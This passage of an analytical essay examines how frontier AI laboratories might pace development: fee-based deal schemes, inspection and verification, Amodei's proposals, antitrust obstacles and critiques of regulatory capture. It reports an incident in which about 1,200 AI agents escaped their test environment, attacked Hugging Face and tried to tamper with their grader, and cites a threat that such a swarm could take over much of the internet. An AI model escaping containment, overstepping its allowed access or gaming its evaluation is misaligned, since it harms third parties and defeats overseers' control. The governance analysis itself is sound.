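- a pair that meets through the matchmaker loses more by being excluded from future deals than it saves by dodging the fee.

The last condition is easier to meet with only a few laboratories, because they will need one another again and will notice who has been excluded.

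The deals also speed up the race, so Kapelko sets the fee equal to the extra damage this is expected to cause. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. Laboratories are less certain to pay it than the paper suggests. Suppose two laboratories are each worth $50 billion and a deal would add 2% to both, a joint gain of $2 billion. Arranging it directly would cost them $1.5 billion, so they would pay the fee only if it were lower than that.

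The 2% jump also raises the risk of catastrophe by bringing deployment forward. If the laboratories normally grow by 20% a year, they would deploy about a tenth of a year sooner. Suppose five years of safety research give an 80% chance of safe deployment. On the curve that Kapelko uses, this chance is then rising by 6.4 percentage points a year, so losing a tenth of a year lowers it by 0.64 points. If a catastrophe would cost the two laboratories $400 billion together, the expected damage from deploying sooner is $2.6 billion. That is more than they gain from the deal, so they would turn it down. Kapelko's formula gives a fee twice as high, because it adds both laboratories' gains in value.

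Smaller deals wouldn't help, because the good and the harm shrink in proportion. With these numbers, laboratories would accept a fee that covered the damage only if a catastrophe would cost the two of them less than about $230 billion. Kapelko assumes that large laboratories gain far more from cooperation than they would pay in any reasonable fee.

If the laboratories do pay, the research fund grows and deployment gradually becomes safer, until there is no technology value at which they would race at an expected loss. Kapelko proves that this happens in finite time, but that spending more is an inefficient way to speed it up. When safety research starts from a low level, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait by only 29%. The scheme also has to start well before the technology is valuable enough for anyone to deploy it.

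It fails if too much of the safety money speeds up capabilities. Research into how models work, for example, can help developers improve them as well as inspect them. Let ρ be the share of the fund's effect that leaks into capabilities in this way. The fund can win its race against the leading laboratory only if ρ is below

A / (A + B)

A rises with the safety progress each dollar buys and with how far the leader still is from deploying. B rises with the capability progress each leaked dollar buys and with the amount of safety work left to do. If A is three times B, the limit is 75%, and if they are equal, it is 50%. Above the limit, arranging more deals never helps. In a stricter version of the calculation, even a small leak makes the fund fail once there are enough deals.

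Kapelko would therefore have the matchmaker pay only for projects that tests show to be nearly unrelated to general capabilities, but admits that no accepted test exists for some kinds of research. Kapelko argues that the scheme should still be no worse than existing safety funding, which isn't filtered this way either. That funding, however, doesn't depend on arranging deals that make laboratories faster.

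### What inspectors would have to see

Unlike the matchmaker's deals, a slowdown requires laboratories to prove that they are not doing something. According to Holland & Knight, a pacing agreement might limit the computing power used in training, the kind of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

Some commitments are easier for rivals to observe than others. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests, which they couldn't detect. The later SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. An agreement that allowed only outside inspection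 would therefore have to limit something cruder, such as the number of chips in one place.

Inspection must also be fast. In the worked example from Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms with a weak preference for pacing could sustain it only if they detected a breach within eight months. Some limits now under discussion cover much shorter periods. Rules about the first two weeks after training need inspectors who are already on site, because a laboratory could break such a rule and finish long before an 11-week review like METR's had started.

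Accuracy matters as much as speed. Suppose the five-signer pledge comes with a fine F, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability p but wrongly convict an honest laboratory with probability e. An honest laboratory expects 10 – eF and a cheat expects 13 – pF. Honesty pays when

(p – e)F > 3

and joining is worthwhile only if eF is below 10. The table assumes that e is 5%.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Smallest fine that deters cheating | Largest fine that honest laboratories would accept |
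|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7 | 200 |
| 10% | 60 | 200 |
| 6% | 300 | 200 |

No fine works in the last row, because any fine large enough to deter cheating would also drive honest laboratories away. Better inspection can solve this problem.

Better inspection exposes more secrets. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept outside access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to training processes. American firms have similar worries about their competitors. Six METR researchers have had nearly the same access as employees at Anthropic since mid-October 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories are not giving the full access they promised, because even those with no misconduct to hide want to protect their intellectual property.

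Inspectors must also be independent of the firms they inspect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's cofounder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. A Chinese official deciding whether to trust the two evaluators' reports would want to know about these ties, though they don't show that either evaluator has been lenient.

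### Amodei's three steps

The current proposals followed an accident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment during a test of hacking skills. According to Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. OpenAI halted some of its training. Axios reported that Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

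On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
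- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to doing so. In the five-laboratory example, the evaluators don't change anyone's payoff, but they let the other laboratories see whether one has slowed. The second step is the pledge, and the third extends it to players whom no shared government can punish.

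Rivals replied within days. Altman agreed with the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI, the only part of these replies that an outsider could later check. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis called the direction correct and pointed to Google DeepMind's own proposal for an industry standards body, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

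*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published on 30 November, gave the first numbers. It set out principles for a law that would cover risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trained a much more capable model could not use it to develop the next ones for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and could block models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei did not propose any levels.

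Anthropic's own measures are milder. It will wait 14 days instead of 60 to 90, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations separate full self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, which he thinks is optimistic, the waits would total 84 days. The proposed legal minimum would add 12 to 18 months, but even that overstates the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

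Häggström is probably right that a two-week delay will do little for safety research. The measures may be more useful as a test of whether rivals will follow, which should be clear by spring. Delaying a training run costs money, so it is better evidence of willingness to slow down than an essay is.

### The law against slowing down together

If laboratories turned these gestures into a contract, they could violate the Sherman Act. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements that restrain trade, but when competitors agree simply to restrict output, courts hold the agreement illegal without considering any justification.

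Felstead compares several versions of an earlier scheme, *Coordinated Pausing* by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under that scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone has investigated and fixed the problem.

| Version | Legal risk | Hold over rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory decides for itself whether to pause | Low, since there is no agreement | None beyond public pressure |
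| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Moderate | The auditor's contracts |
| The laboratories sign a pact with one another | High | The pact's own penalties |

Commitment, notification, verification and penalties all make a pause more likely to hold. A prosecutor would also use them to prove that competitors had made an illegal agreement. The assurance contract among five laboratories has the same weakness because it is a written promise by competitors to restrict output together.

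A safety rationale might not protect an agreement between laboratories from antitrust law. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Laboratories could fight for an exception, but they would risk triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

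Amodei therefore asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Altman is right about much of the plan, because a laboratory can admit evaluators or delay a model without consulting anyone. Holland & Knight adds that a court would view a joint investment in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a joint decision to slow down. But a company can't safely promise on its own to slow down if its competitors do.

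The cleanest solution is a statute, because laboratories that follow the same law are not conspiring. Like an assurance contract, the statute could have a threshold, with its limits taking effect once the government certified that foreign rivals had accepted similar ones. All the laboratories in one country would then act as a single party, which would end free-riding among them and leave only the problem between states.

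### What binds and what doesn't

No such statute exists. The nearest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed on 29 September. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, a team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

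On 3 December the companies agreed that by the end of the month they would hire auditors, form the internal teams and announce how they will put the controls in place. The wording for the boards is softer. According to CNA's report, the companies "will aim" to have board committees meet by 31 January. The dates will at least make it easy to see who has done nothing, but they won't make the audits comparable because, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed, the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing.

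The British Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is a proposal for negotiation and does not bind any other government.

| Measure | Who has accepted it | What happens to a party that ignores it |
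|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has begun; OpenAI has promised | Bad publicity |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay | Anthropic, as experiments | Nothing |
| White House accord | Six companies | Bad publicity, perhaps the president's displeasure |
| Joint limits on the rate of progress | Nobody; several chief executives favour pacing in general | There is nothing yet to ignore |
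| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Both governments | Nothing, since it sets no limit on development |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet; Britain has proposed it | There is nothing yet to ignore |
| Sherman Act | Applies to all these companies in the United States | Lawsuits and triple damages |

The only measure in the table that a court can enforce is the one that discourages companies from slowing down together.

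Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, but supervisors are backed by government penalties, while an evaluator who finds a breach at Anthropic can only publish it or resign. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors would have no effect without serious penalties behind them. Amodei has since moved closer to Karpf's position, writing in November that self-regulation is not enough and that compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

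Even when rules are binding, companies can comply in form only. thezvi argues that a company could game almost any required risk report, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's AI law and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

### Who gains from a slower race

Some critics think the whole project is self-serving. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading laboratories "a cartel by any other name". *The American Conservative* argues that costly rules would crush newcomers who cannot afford to comply. These criticisms rest on the economist George Stigler's older theory that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* adds that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to go public, so it would benefit from a rule that kept companies in their current positions.

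Amodei's answer is to apply the law only to frontier companies and leave them liable for the harm they cause. The exemption would spare small firms the cost of audits and evaluators, but a growing firm about to reach the frontier would have to pay it in full just as it began to threaten the leaders.

Pacing itself protects the leader under some kinds of limit but not others. Suppose the leading laboratory is at level 10 and its rival is at level 8. If each may advance by one level a year, the gap stays at two levels. If nobody may go beyond level 11 until safety research catches up, the leader can advance by one level and the rival by three, and they end up equal. The capability thresholds in Amodei's November essay resemble the second rule, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that he wants to lock in a lead. His waiting period is closer to the first rule.

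A rule that lets followers catch up invites the opposite complaint, that pacing would give China the lead. If China is eight months behind and the United States halves its speed but China does not, China draws level after 16 months. In that time the United States makes the progress it would have made in eight months at full speed, so it gains eight months for safety work. A country that slows down alone can therefore gain at most as much time as its lead, unless it is willing to fall behind. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to restrain China.

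The main measure is export controls on chips, which Amodei wants to keep and tighten. They would lengthen the time available, but they make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut the country out of global governance. *The New Indian Express* cites a model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race in which the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. In that model, the follower stops sprinting once it believes a catastrophe would do it more harm, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. Yet Amodei's first essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

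Chip controls could work like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, as a penalty that ends when a country joins. The United States would have to offer to relax the controls in return for a slowdown it could verify. As long as China expects the controls to stay even if it slows down, they give it no reason to sign.
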